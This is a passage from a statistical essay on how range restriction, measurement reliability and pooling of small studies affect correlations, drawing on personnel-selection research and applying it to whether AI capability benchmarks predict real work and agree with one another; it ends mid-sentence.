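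Analysts can estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. If both measures contain error, they divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose a study of frontier models finds a correlation of 0.36 between benchmark scores and work performance, and the benchmark's reliability among those models is 0.44. Dividing 0.36 by √0.44 gives 0.54. The corrected figure is useful to the benchmark's designers, who can reduce error by adding questions but can't make the leading models less alike. The correlation is still 0.36 for a buyer using the existing scores.

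Correcting a correlation for both range and reliability can count the same loss twice. Reliability is low at the frontier because the range is narrow, so correcting for range already restores much of the correlation lost to measurement error. If an analyst corrects 0.36 to 0.79 for range and then divides by the square root of the frontier reliability, √0.44, the result is 1.19, which is impossible for a correlation. The corrected correlation refers to the wide panel, so the analyst should use that panel's reliability, 0.95. Dividing 0.79 by √0.95 gives 0.81. When the starting figures are less extreme, the same mistake produces a plausible number and is harder to notice.

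### When something other than the score selects the models

Most people count a model as frontier because it was released recently or has a strong overall reputation, not because it reached a minimum score on the benchmark they are studying. The range of scores on that benchmark narrows as a side effect. Psychologists call this indirect range restriction, and Le and Schmidt consider it almost universal in their field.

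How much the scores narrow depends on how closely they follow whatever did the selecting. *Indirect Selection*, from the same textbook as the SAT example, gives the relation as

u(score) = √(1 − c² + c² × u(selector)²)

where c is the correlation between the score and the selector in the full group. *The Price of Intelligence (2026)* reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and capability across 757 models. If c is 0.88, even a group of models released on the same day would have a u of about 0.47. In Zhu's data, where release date explains about half the variation in the leading factor, u for that factor would be about 0.7. A shortlist with a u of 0.3 must therefore usually have been narrowed by capability as well as by date.

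Indirect selection can lower a correlation more than the simple formula implies. Selecting models by a minimum score limits both the real differences between them and the errors in their scores, while selecting by release date or general ability leaves the errors at full size. In the running example, real differences between frontier models would then have a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 19.5 in the wide panel, which is a ratio of 0.21 instead of 0.3. With these figures, Le and Schmidt's equation gives a correlation of 0.18 at the frontier, half of what direct selection would leave. The higher scorer of a random pair would be better at the work only 56% of the time.

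The slope changes too, which limits the test described above. More than half of the variation in scores at the frontier is error, so an extra point is associated with only 0.28 extra jobs, down from 0.59, even though the benchmark is just as relevant to the work. Dividing each slope by the reliability in its own group gives 0.62 both times, so an analyst who knows both reliabilities can still compare the slopes fairly.

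Like error, selection on a third variable can flatten the slope. Another of Dunbar and Linn's simulations selected people on a variable that correlated at 0.90 with the predictor. The slope was 0.60 in the full sample, 0.53 in the top half and 0.41 in the top tenth. A flatter slope may therefore just reflect how the analyst chose the models, though a steady slope is good evidence that a benchmark has kept its validity.

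Selection can also reverse which of two benchmarks appears to predict better. Dunbar and Linn give an example in which the test used for selection correlates with performance at 0.50 and another test at 0.45. Among people in the top 30% on the selection test, its correlation falls to 0.29, while the other test's falls only to 0.33. By the same reasoning, a study that uses a well-known index to define the frontier will tend to make that index look like a worse predictor than a benchmark that wasn't used to choose the models.

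If the variable used for selection was recorded, an analyst can use a correction called Case III, which requires that variable's standard deviation in the full group and its correlations with both measures. Le and Schmidt note that this information is rarely available in hiring, because selection depends on things like recommendation letters. AI researchers who select models purely by release date are better placed, since the dates are public, but those who select by reputation have the same problem as employers.

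Case IV, which John Hunter, Schmidt and Le developed, does not require data on the selecting variable. It assumes that selection affects the criterion only through the ability that the predictor measures. *Revisiting Case IV* points out that nobody can test this assumption and argues that it may be hard to meet. It looks doubtful for AI models chosen by release date, because newer models may also be better at using tools or following long instructions, and these skills affect their work even when a given benchmark doesn't measure them. The figure of 0.18 above depends on the same assumption.

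*Not Restricted to Selection Research* describes a later approach, which uses the narrowing of both measures. *Indirect Selection* tests both kinds of correction on the admissions data by selecting people on their verbal SAT scores and correlating their mathematics SAT scores with their ACT scores. The correlation was 0.61 in the full sample and 0.49 in the selected one. A correction that assumed selection worked only through the mathematics score gave 0.57, while one that used the narrowing of both measures gave 0.69. The first estimate was too low and the second too high, and an analyst without the full sample would not have known which was closer.

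### Ceilings and bent relations

Benchmarks with a maximum score also tend to break the straight-line assumption. In the item response model described earlier, if all of a benchmark's questions have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, improving from 94% to 99% takes about nine times as large an increase in ability as improving from 50% to 55%. If useful work rises steadily with ability, a point near the ceiling corresponds to a far larger increase in useful work than a point in the middle. A ceiling on the criterion has the opposite effect. It flattens the line, because when a client already accepts nearly everything, a better model can't gain many more acceptances.

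Such bends make corrected correlations wrong in predictable directions. According to the studies that Dunbar and Linn review, the corrected correlation is too low when the line is flatter at extreme scores and can be too high when the line is steeper there. It also tends to be too high when the scatter is smaller at the extremes. In simulations with both a flatter line and less scatter, the flatter line usually had the larger effect. But Gross (1982) showed in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range* that the formula can be exact even for some curved relations with uneven scatter. Dunbar and Linn recommend plotting the data before correcting anything. For benchmarks, converting percentages to an ability scale first may straighten the line.

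*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) estimated how many independent ways 134 coding agents differed in which SWE-bench Verified tasks they could solve. The number fell as the agents improved, which could have meant that newer agents were becoming more alike in their skills. To check, Sha and Zhao selected 70 tasks on which the variation in results had stayed about the same. The decline disappeared on those tasks, so at least part of it was a ceiling effect from agents solving nearly everything.

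### How selection can produce a negative correlation

The largest distortion occurs when a group is selected on a combination of the two measures being compared. Suppose the group includes only models whose average score on two benchmarks is high enough. A model that is weak on one benchmark can get in only by being strong on the other. Within the group, a low score on one therefore tends to go with a high score on the other, even if the two are unrelated among models in general. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

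Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, simulated it. Two tests that correlated at 0.50 had a correlation of only 0.05 among people in the top half on their sum. Two unrelated tests had a correlation of −0.47. When the two measures have equal weight, the formula in their appendix simplifies to

restricted r = [(1 + r)u² − (1 − r)] / [(1 + r)u² + (1 − r)]

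Here u is the restriction ratio of the combined score. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 before selection and u is 0.3, which is roughly what keeping the top 1% would produce, the correlation among the selected models is −0.13. If the models were selected on only one of the benchmarks, with the same u, the correlation would be 0.36.

Sackett and colleagues also found the effect in admissions to medical and dental schools in Belgium. Among 1,787 students who had passed, scores on a science test and a reasoning test correlated at 0.13. Both tests counted towards the total that decided admission. Correcting for selection on that total raised the correlation to 0.46, whereas the ordinary correction for direct selection raised it only to 0.16.

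Employers choose whom to hire before they can see how well applicants do the job, but buyers of AI models often already know how well a model works for other people. A model with mediocre benchmark scores may reach a buyer's shortlist because programmers like using it, while another may qualify on its scores alone. Within the shortlist, benchmark scores could then correlate negatively with the quality of the models' work, even though they predict it well among models in general.

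Some benchmarks do correlate negatively, though Berkson's paradox isn't always the reason. Sha and Zhao compared the mathematics benchmark MATH with MuSR, which tests reasoning over several steps. The two had a rank correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard but −0.64 in a subset of 188. The subset contained the models with more detailed results, and well-known models were over-represented in it. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes. However, adjusting for size within the subset barely changed the correlation, so they suggest that selection or differences in training also contributed. Berkson's paradox would be one such selection effect if models became well known for a high average score, but the data don't show how the models were chosen. Within the subset, an average of the two benchmarks is a poor guide to either, because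 no weighted average can correlate above 0.42 with both.

### What a corrected correlation is for

Every correction estimates the correlation in some wider group, so the result depends on which group the analyst chooses. Dunbar and Linn illustrate this with a test that the US Marine Corps used to assign recruits to clerical training. Among trainees for communications centres, test scores correlated at 0.19 with final course grades. Correcting to the full range of young Americans in 1980 gave 0.56, but leaving out roughly the lowest-scoring fifth gave 0.47. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) describes a long dispute over whether hiring studies should correct to the whole workforce or to the applicants for a particular job. For AI, the wider group might be every model since 2022 or only those from the past year, and including older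 models will usually raise the corrected correlation.

Correcting a correlation for a narrow range also increases its uncertainty. In Dunbar and Linn's calculations, with 100 cases and a u of one third, an observed correlation of 0.19 becomes 0.50 after correction. The standard error roughly doubles to 0.20, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.9. Studies of frontier models often have far fewer than 100 cases.

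Corrected correlations are useful for comparing studies whose panels differ in range, or for asking whether a benchmark measures something relevant. They can also help a company decide whether to replace a much older model. But a company choosing among the current leaders needs the uncorrected correlation from a group as narrow as its shortlist, because its candidates don't span the wider range that the correction restores. In the running example, the corrected correlation of 0.79 implies that when two models are picked from the full range, the higher-scoring one is the better worker 79% of the time. For two models picked from the frontier group, the figure is 62%, or 56% if the group was selected by release date or general ability.

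## Pooling small studies without correcting too much

A group of models as narrow as a buyer's shortlist may contain only ten models. The obvious remedy for such a small sample is to combine several small studies. Researchers who study hiring have done this since the 1970s, and they still disagree about how much to correct the combined result.

### How little ten models can show

The standard interval for a correlation uses a conversion devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

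z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. To get a 95% interval, the analyst takes z plus and minus 1.96 standard errors and converts both ends back into correlations. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.38. The interval for the correlation then runs from −0.19 to 0.86, so the benchmark could have no predictive value or a great deal.

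A narrow range makes the shortage of models worse because it weakens the correlation, and a weaker correlation takes more models to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a study needs about 3 + (2.8/z)² models, where z is the Fisher transform of the correlation. That is 10 models for a correlation of 0.79, 29 for 0.5, and 59 for 0.36, the running example's correlation at the frontier. Detecting the correlation of 0.18 that remained after indirect selection would take about 240 models.

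Significant results from small studies also overestimate the correlation. With ten models, only a correlation of at least 0.63 counts as significant. If the true correlation is 0.36, about one study in six will reach that level, and all of those will report a correlation far above the true one. Someone who reads only the significant results will think the benchmark predicts much better than it does.

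Fisher's formula assumes that each model is an independent case. Many studies reach a larger n by testing one model at several reasoning settings, as Zhu did, but two settings of one model tend to be good and bad at the same things. A rough formula for the effective number of cases is

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × a × b]

Here m is the number of settings per model, a is the correlation between two settings of the same model on the benchmark, and b is the corresponding correlation for the work. Suppose a study tests ten models at three settings each, and a and b are both 0.8. The 30 configurations then carry about as much information as 13 independent cases. For an observed correlation of 0.5, the confidence interval widens from between 0.17 and 0.73 to roughly between −0.07 and 0.82. The wider interval includes zero, so the correlation is no longer statistically significant.

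Models from one developer overlap in a similar way, since they often share training data and methods. If one of a company's models scores well but does disappointing work, its other models probably will too, so three of them should not count as three independent pieces of evidence. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can create the same dependence between models from different companies. Analysts rarely know enough to quantify these overlaps, but they can at least repeat the calculation with one setting per model, and then with each developer left out in turn.

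### How hiring researchers combine their studies

An employer who wants to know whether a test predicts job performance may have only a few dozen employees to check it on. *The Case for Validity Generalization* (Rafilson, 1991) compares relying on such a study to forecasting a national election from a poll of 15 voters. Rafilson, who worked for a test vendor, argued that employers should combine many local studies instead. The method, a form of meta-analysis, has four steps.

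1. Average the correlations, giving each study a weight equal to its number of cases.
2. Calculate how much the correlations vary around that average.
3. Subtract the variance that sampling error alone would produce, which is about (1 − r̄²)² / (n̄ − 1), where r̄ is the average correlation and n̄ the average number of cases.
4. Correct the average, and whatever variation is left, for unreliable measures and for range restriction.

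Suppose five studies each test a different set of ten frontier models and find correlations of 0.75, 0.55, 0.55, 0.10 and −0.15 between benchmark scores and accepted work. Their average is 0.36 and their variance is 0.110. If the benchmark predicted equally well in all five settings, sampling error alone would still produce a variance of about 0.084, roughly three-quarters of the apparent disagreement. The remaining variance of 0.026, a standard deviation of 0.16, is very uncertain with only five studies.

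The largest real example is the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which US employment offices used to refer jobseekers to employers. *GATB Validities* (1989), a National Academies committee's review of 755 studies, reports correlations between cognitive scores and performance at work or in training that ranged from below −0.2 to above 0.7. Much of this variation came from small samples. In the 33 studies with more than 300 workers, no correlation was negative or above 0.5, and 85% were between 0.11 and 0.30, compared with 52% across all the studies.

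The subtraction in step 3 is only approximate when the range is narrow. *Sampling Variance in the Correlation Coefficient Under Indirect Range Restriction* (Aguinis and Whitehead, 1997) reports simulations in which selection on a third variable made the sampling variance up to 8.5% larger than the formula predicts. An analyst who uses the formula will then mistake a little of the noise for real differences between settings. This error is small compared with those that can arise in step 4.

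### Where the restriction ratios come from

Correcting each study separately would require that study's restriction ratio, but most studies don't report how widely the applicants' scores spread. So meta-analysts have usually averaged the ratios from the few studies that do and applied that average to the rest.

For the GATB, no applicant data existed. John Hunter, who analysed 515 of the studies for the US Employment Service, assumed that the applicant pool for every job was the entire US workforce. He estimated the spread of the workforce's test scores by pooling the workers from all the studies. The National Academies committee calculated that this correction raised modest correlations by 25%. Hunter also assumed that supervisors' ratings had a reliability of 0.60, which raised the correlations by another 29%, for a combined increase of 61%.

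The committee rejected the assumption about applicants, since highly educated people tend not to apply for minimum-wage jobs and new school leavers tend not to apply for management. It assumed a reliability of 0.80 and did not correct for range, so it raised each correlation by only 12%. For cognitive scores, Hunter's overall figure was 0.47, while the committee's figure for 264 more recent studies was 0.22. The corrections explain only part of that gap, because the recent studies also found weaker correlations before any correction.

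For a time, specialists worried mainly that they were correcting too little. In 2006, Le and Schmidt cited work by Hunter and others, who argued that the usual formula seriously underestimated the GATB's validity because it assumed that employers had selected workers on the test itself.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued the opposite in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. They examined five common ways of compiling and applying borrowed ratios and concluded that each often corrects far too much. They explained the central mistake in a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Restriction ratios usually come from studies that test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. The range of test scores among those hired can be very narrow, because the employer may have used the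 test to choose them. But about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses test current employees, almost none of whom were hired using the test under study.

The formula for indirect selection in the previous section shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an employer hired the top tenth of applicants on another measure that correlates at 0.5 with the test. The restriction ratio for test scores is then 0.89. Correcting with that ratio should raise an observed correlation of 0.25 to only about 0.28, but a ratio of 0.67 borrowed from elsewhere would raise it to 0.36.

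Sackett and colleagues also warn practitioners against several other shortcuts:

- Some analysts convert the share of applicants hired into a restriction ratio, which works only if the test alone decided whom the employer hired.
- Some use a test publisher's norms for the general population, whose scores may vary much more than those of the people who apply for a particular job.
- Some apply an average ratio from an earlier meta-analysis to a new study of applicants, although the ratios behind such averages often vary widely.

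When there is no credible ratio, they advise making no correction and saying that the result is probably too low. A summary from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, shortens this to "when in doubt, don't correct".

### What the revision changed

The table compares the revised figures with the 1998 estimates by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter that the field had relied on. Both sets are estimates of how well each method predicts overall job performance. The last column gives the range expected to contain 80% of the true correlations across settings.

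| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |

Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions, had been level with cognitive ability tests and just behind work samples, but now ranked first. Some of the changes reflect newer data, but many come from removing the range correction. The 0.31 for cognitive ability is corrected for the unreliability of performance ratings but not for range. Sackett and colleagues assumed a reliability of 0.60, so 0.31 corresponds to an observed correlation of about 0.24.

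The revision also affects which tests an employer would choose. Dropping the cognitive ability test from a set of six common methods lowers the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the older figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones. A company choosing benchmarks for its own index could be misled in the same way if it corrected some correlations more than others.

Estimates also depend on assumptions about reliability. In assessment centres, candidates for mostly managerial jobs work through simulated tasks. After evidence emerged that ratings of managers have a reliability of only 0.46, Sackett and colleagues raised their estimate for this method from 0.29 to 0.33. That change moved it from eighth place to a tie for fourth, with no new test results.

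Newer data have lowered the estimate for cognitive ability again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16. Correcting for unreliable ratings, and for restricted range only in the studies of applicants, raised it to 0.22.

### The case for correcting anyway

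Critics reply that making no correction is also an assumption, and often a worse one. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, point out that researchers can measure how widely current employees' scores vary. The GATB manual lists the standard deviation for every sample, and these were well below the workforce's. GATB studies make up 88% of those behind the revised figure for cognitive ability. Hiring, early dismissals and promotions can all narrow the range, and Ones and Viswesvaran consider a correction necessary whichever of these is the cause. They also argue that caution doesn't justify leaving a known loss uncorrected, because a deliberately low estimate is still biased.

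They also have an answer to the objection about the workforce. A 1994 study that Sackett co-wrote found that the standard deviation of applicants' scores is on average only 10% smaller than that of national norms, so an analyst could reduce the workforce's standard deviation by 10% before correcting for range restriction. The effect on the GATB results depends on which account of Hunter's work one follows. Both sides of the recent dispute discuss a restriction ratio of 0.67. The adjustment raises that ratio to 0.74, and the correction then raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.33. The National Academies committee put the average ratio at 0.80, which the adjustment raises to 0.89, and the same correlation then rises only to 0.28.

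Sackett and colleagues have a harder time explaining why studies of applicants and current employees find similar correlations. If the range were much narrower among newly hired applicants than among current employees, studies of applicants should find weaker correlations. With ratios of 0.67 and 0.90, for example, a full-range correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.21 among applicants and 0.27 among employees. Cucina and Hayes cite a large 1980 review in which the observed correlations averaged 0.23 among applicants and 0.21 among employees, and the National Academies committee found no consistent difference in the GATB data either. This suggests that the range is restricted by a similar amount in both kinds of study, but it doesn't show how much. The committee also noted that the labels are crude, because nobody recorded whether employers in the applicant studies had used the test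 to hire.

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, notes that employers might select on ability without giving a test, because they ask for educational qualifications and hold interviews, both of which correlate with cognitive ability. People also gradually move towards jobs that suit their abilities. Kulikowski adds that the 1998 figure applied to jobs of medium complexity while the 2022 one mixes all levels, so the two are not strictly comparable. The evidence for structured interviews, now the top-ranked predictor, is also thinner, with 105 samples and 7,864 people against 884 samples and 88,894 people for cognitive ability.

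*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) identified conditions under which the range of test scores among current employees would be narrow enough to matter. Sackett and colleagues accept that such conditions exist. In their simulations, the effect became meaningful when the test correlated above 0.70 with the method the employer had used to select people and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. They think few of the pooled studies meet both conditions, and they again defended the view that such settings are uncommon in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023). They don't object to correcting when the necessary data exist.

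The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to do when a study lacks those data. Steel and Fariborzi (2024) support part of the 2022 argument in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*, where they trace overestimates of the validity of cognitive ability to the use of national norms instead of the spread among recent local applicants. But range restriction among current employees is probably not always negligible, given the measured spreads in the GATB manual and the similar results from applicants and employees. A local applicant pool gives the best figure. Without one, the true correlation probably lies between the uncorrected value and the value corrected to the whole workforce.

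Cucina and Hayes point to the choice of performance measure, which may matter more than the range correction. In one set of studies, cognitive ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which workers carry out job tasks under observation. Neither figure includes a range correction, and the difference between them is larger than the drop from 0.51 to 0.31. Sackett and colleagues respond that hands-on tests show what people can do when they try their hardest, not how they usually work. Pooling AI studies that use client decisions with studies that use realistic test tasks would mix two criteria that differ in a similar way.

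### AI models have no applicant pool

Sackett and colleagues' main reason for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected does not apply to frontier models. They assume that the test correlates only weakly with the basis on which people were selected. In AI that correlation is strong, since the correlations reported earlier between release date and capability, and between pairs of benchmarks, are both above 0.70. Frontier models are also a small fraction of all models. Both conditions for a large effect are therefore likely to hold, and the narrow range probably lowers most correlations at the frontier substantially.

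Deciding how far to correct is harder, because AI research has no equivalent of a job's applicant pool, which is a definite group even when data on it is missing. Researchers have to choose which models count as the full group. The table corrects the running example (ten frontier models, a standard deviation of 6 points and a correlation of 0.36) to four invented reference groups.

| Reference group | Standard deviation of scores | Restriction ratio u | Corrected correlation |
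|---|---|---|---|
| Models from the past six months | 8 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Models from the past 18 months | 12 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Models since 2022 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Models since 2022, with many very small ones | 30 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

The ten models and their work are the same in every row. The proportion of small, weak models in the reference group also changes u. Suppose strong models average 70 points and small ones 20, each with a standard deviation of 6 points. If small models make up a tenth of the reference group, its overall standard deviation is 16 points and u is 0.37. If they make up half, the standard deviation is 26 points and u is 0.23. On a public leaderboard, that proportion may depend on how many hobbyists submitted variants of small open models, which is unrelated to the models a company might buy.

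Correcting to every model on record is like Hunter's use of the whole workforce as the reference group, but is harder to justify. Cucina and Hayes argue that the workforce was a reasonable reference group for the GATB's original purpose, because employment offices used the test with unemployed people who might have gone into almost any job. Few AI buyers consider such a wide range of models. A company comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, isn't also considering a small model from 2022.

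With only ten models, a correction adds a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval around 0.36 runs from −0.35 to 0.81. Correcting both ends with u = 0.3 widens it to between −0.78 and 0.98, around a corrected value of 0.79. Reporting only the 0.79 makes an almost uninformative study look like strong evidence.

### When every study tests the same models

Pooling works less well for AI than for hiring. Two hiring studies at different companies test different people, so their sampling errors are independent and tend to cancel. Five AI studies from the same month may each measure a different kind of work but all test the same ten leading models. If one model happens to score highly on the benchmark but do poor work, it may lower the correlation in all five. Averaging the studies reduces the noise from measuring the work, but the average is still based on ten models and may be little more certain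 than one good study.

The subtraction in step 3 goes wrong for the same reason. The formula assumes that the studies are independent. If each covers ten models and the true correlation is 0.36, their correlations should have a standard deviation of about 0.29. Studies that share their models will usually agree more closely, so subtracting the expected variance can leave nothing. An analyst may then conclude that the benchmark predicts equally well for every kind of work, when the studies agree only because they share the same sampling error. To avoid this, the analyst can average each model's results across studies before calculating the correlation, or resample whole models, with all their results, when estimating the error.

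Pooling studies from different years gives more distinct models but risks mixing periods in which the benchmark worked differently. The GATB's average validity fell between the studies that Hunter used and the later ones, from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.21 for cognitive scores and from 0.25 to 0.13 for tests of coordination and dexterity. The National Academies committee checked whether the later studies covered different jobs, used different measures of performance or had a narrower range of scores. None of these explained the decline, and the range had become slightly wider. An AI benchmark's questions can leak and its top scores can approach the ceiling within months, so an average over several years of studies could easily describe a relation that no longer holds.

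### Reporting a pooled correlation

The weighted average and the estimate of sampling error remain useful as long as the analyst counts distinct models. The analyst should report the observed correlation first, with its interval, the number of models and developers, and the standard deviation of the scores. Readers can then see how narrow the group was and apply a different correction if necessary.

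A corrected figure needs a named population and a restriction ratio measured in it. For AI models, the closest thing to an applicant pool is the set of models a buyer would seriously consider before looking at their scores. For one company, that might be the 40 models that its cloud provider offers and its security team has approved. AI researchers have an advantage because benchmark scores are often public even for models that nobody has tried on the job. If the company has trial results for only ten of the 40 models but scores for all of them, it can calculate the restriction ratio, u, directly instead of borrowing one. If it also knows how it picked the ten, for example by price or release date, it can use the correction designed for selection on a third variable.

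Studies that test different sets of models need separate ratios. One study might test 10 models released in the same quarter, while another tests 50 from the past three years. Applying the first study's ratio to both would overcorrect the second, which already covers most of the range, and would repeat the mistake of treating current employees like newly hired applicants. If a study doesn't give the spread of its scores, the analyst can leave its correlation uncorrected and report it separately.

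Any correction for unreliable measurement of the work should also be made separately. When the reliability estimate comes from the selected group, Sackett and colleagues advise correcting for unreliability before correcting for range restriction. If there are several plausible reliability estimates, the highest is the cautious choice, because a lower one produces a larger correction.

In the example of the company with 40 approved models, a full report might give a correlation of 0.36 among ten models from four developers, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.81. It might also give the standard deviation of scores, which is 6 points among the ten and 12 among all 40, and the correlation after correcting for that difference, which is 0.61. The company would use 0.61 when drawing up a shortlist from the 40 and 0.36 when choosing among the ten.

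## Whether capability benchmarks agree once release date is removed

Researchers have studied agreement between benchmarks in much more depth than how well benchmarks predict performance on real work, because benchmark scores are public and records of real work mostly aren't. If capability benchmarks rank the leading models in the same order, it hardly matters which one a buyer consults. Otherwise, a model's lead on one benchmark is weak evidence that it leads on another.

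### Agreement in wide panels

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes rank correlations between the benchmarks in its database. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The methods note on the same page swaps the last two figures and counts 15 benchmarks, but only the first version fits Epoch AI's conclusion that agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them. Other wide panels give similar results. Zhu's average correlation was 0.79, and *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench and GPQA across 34 models.

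Epoch AI attaches two warnings to its figures. First, some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common, and with five models the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.4 to 0.98. Second, benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate highly with each other. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that benchmarks could rank some of them differently.

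### One number for many benchmarks

When all benchmarks correlate positively with each other, a single number per model can summarize much of the table of scores. The dimension which that number measures is called the general factor. Epoch AI estimates it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which used 39 benchmarks at launch.

The method resembles item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of questions. Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and discrimination at the same time. A benchmark is rated difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the index can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's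 time horizon.

The index's correlations with its component benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Each benchmark is an input to the index, so it is partly being correlated with itself. A model needs only four scores to get an index value. Epoch AI warns that specialised models may rank lower than they deserve and that developers can inflate a model's index value by optimising for well-known benchmarks.

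One clear advantage of a combined scale at the frontier is its precision. *The Price of Intelligence* builds a similar scale, on which the typical standard error falls from 0.187 in the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 in the most capable fifth, because developers and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks. The paper had predicted that the scale would be least precise for the best models, because many tests are too easy for them. That precision depends on the assumption that one dimension is enough to describe capability. If two leading models have different strengths, a small standard error on their overall capability doesn't help a buyer who needs only one of those strengths.

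### How date adjustment works

Benchmark scores could correlate because they measure the same ability, or because developers improve many separate abilities over time. In both cases, a 2026 model beats a 2023 model on nearly everything. Date adjustment tries to separate these explanations by removing the part of each score that a model's release date predicts.

The analyst fits a line to each benchmark,

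score = b₀ + b₁ × release date + remainder

and then correlates the remainders instead of the scores. Suppose scores on a benchmark rise by two points a month, and a model released six months after the panel's average date scores 15 points above the average. Its date accounts for 12 of those points, and the remaining three are its adjusted score. If two benchmarks agree only because both improve with time, their remainders will be unrelated.

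Adjusting for release date also removes real progress, since better data and training methods are much of the reason later models are more capable. The adjusted scores show whether a model is good for its date, which is what a buyer comparing models released in the same month needs to know.

### Zhu's study of twelve benchmarks

Zhu applied date adjustment to results that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Of 548 model configurations, 421 had enough benchmark scores to qualify, but the main results come from the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid or practical work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking (banking workflows) and τ²-Bench (using software tools). The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

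Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, and the threshold for each, before collecting the data. The first was that one factor would account for more than half of the variation the benchmarks share, and it accounted for 74.5%. Parallel analysis, a standard check that compares the strength of each factor with what random data would produce, also supported a single factor. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, above the 1.79 for random data, while the second had a strength of 0.91, below the 1.57 for random data.

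Zhu also expected the leading factor to follow release date and to lose at least 15 percentage points of its share after date adjustment. The factor did follow release date, but its share fell by 14.9 points, to 59.6%, so Zhu recorded the second prediction as a narrow failure. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with a large fall, no fall or a small rise. The 15-point threshold matters little, because Zhu based it on a misreading of an earlier study by Kearns and kept it after discovering the mistake.

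The share is also unstable. Keeping only one configuration of each model leaves 89 of the 96, yet the share before adjustment rises to 90.2% and the drop after adjustment grows to 24.1 points. Using ranks instead of scores gives a share of 94.5% before adjustment. The general factor dominates in every version, but the study can't establish how much of it is due to date.

A correlation is easier to interpret than a share, and the reported figures allow a rough estimate of one. Release date explains about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor. Suppose that it affects each benchmark only through that factor. With an average correlation of 0.79, date then explains 0.79 × 0.5, or about 40%, of the variation in each benchmark, and the correlation between two adjusted benchmarks is

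adjusted r = (0.79 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) = 0.65

Two benchmarks that would put a random pair of models in the same order 79% of the time would do so about 73% of the time after adjustment for release date. On this estimate, some of the agreement comes from the shared trend over time, but most of it does not.

### Predicting economic benchmarks from the rest

Zhu's other two hypotheses concern whether the economic benchmarks measure anything the other benchmarks don't. They did not form a separate factor on the test fixed in advance. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, but Terminal-Bench Hard and a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers loaded on it more strongly than some of the economic benchmarks did.

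In the last test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using only models that had been left out when fitting the prediction. Release date and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation. A single index, the plain average of the other eleven scores, explained 77%. Three factors explained 81%, a statistically significant improvement over the single index. The improvement was still significant with one configuration per model, so repeated versions of the same model did not cause it.

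Those extra four points depend on the statistical method. With two kinds of linear regression, three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks better than the single index did, but with two methods based on decision trees, they did worse on all four. The linear methods were more accurate overall, which is a reason to prefer their results, but 96 cases are few for tree methods. The three factors also improved predictions for the non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The whole set, and not just the economic benchmarks, therefore seems to contain a little information that a single average leaves out.

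Zhu predicted GDPval from eleven predictors that included the other three economic benchmarks, so the 77% does not show that a buyer could ignore GDPval and rely on academic tests. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four economic benchmarks at once.

Zhu turns the two kinds of test into a protocol for anyone who builds a new benchmark:

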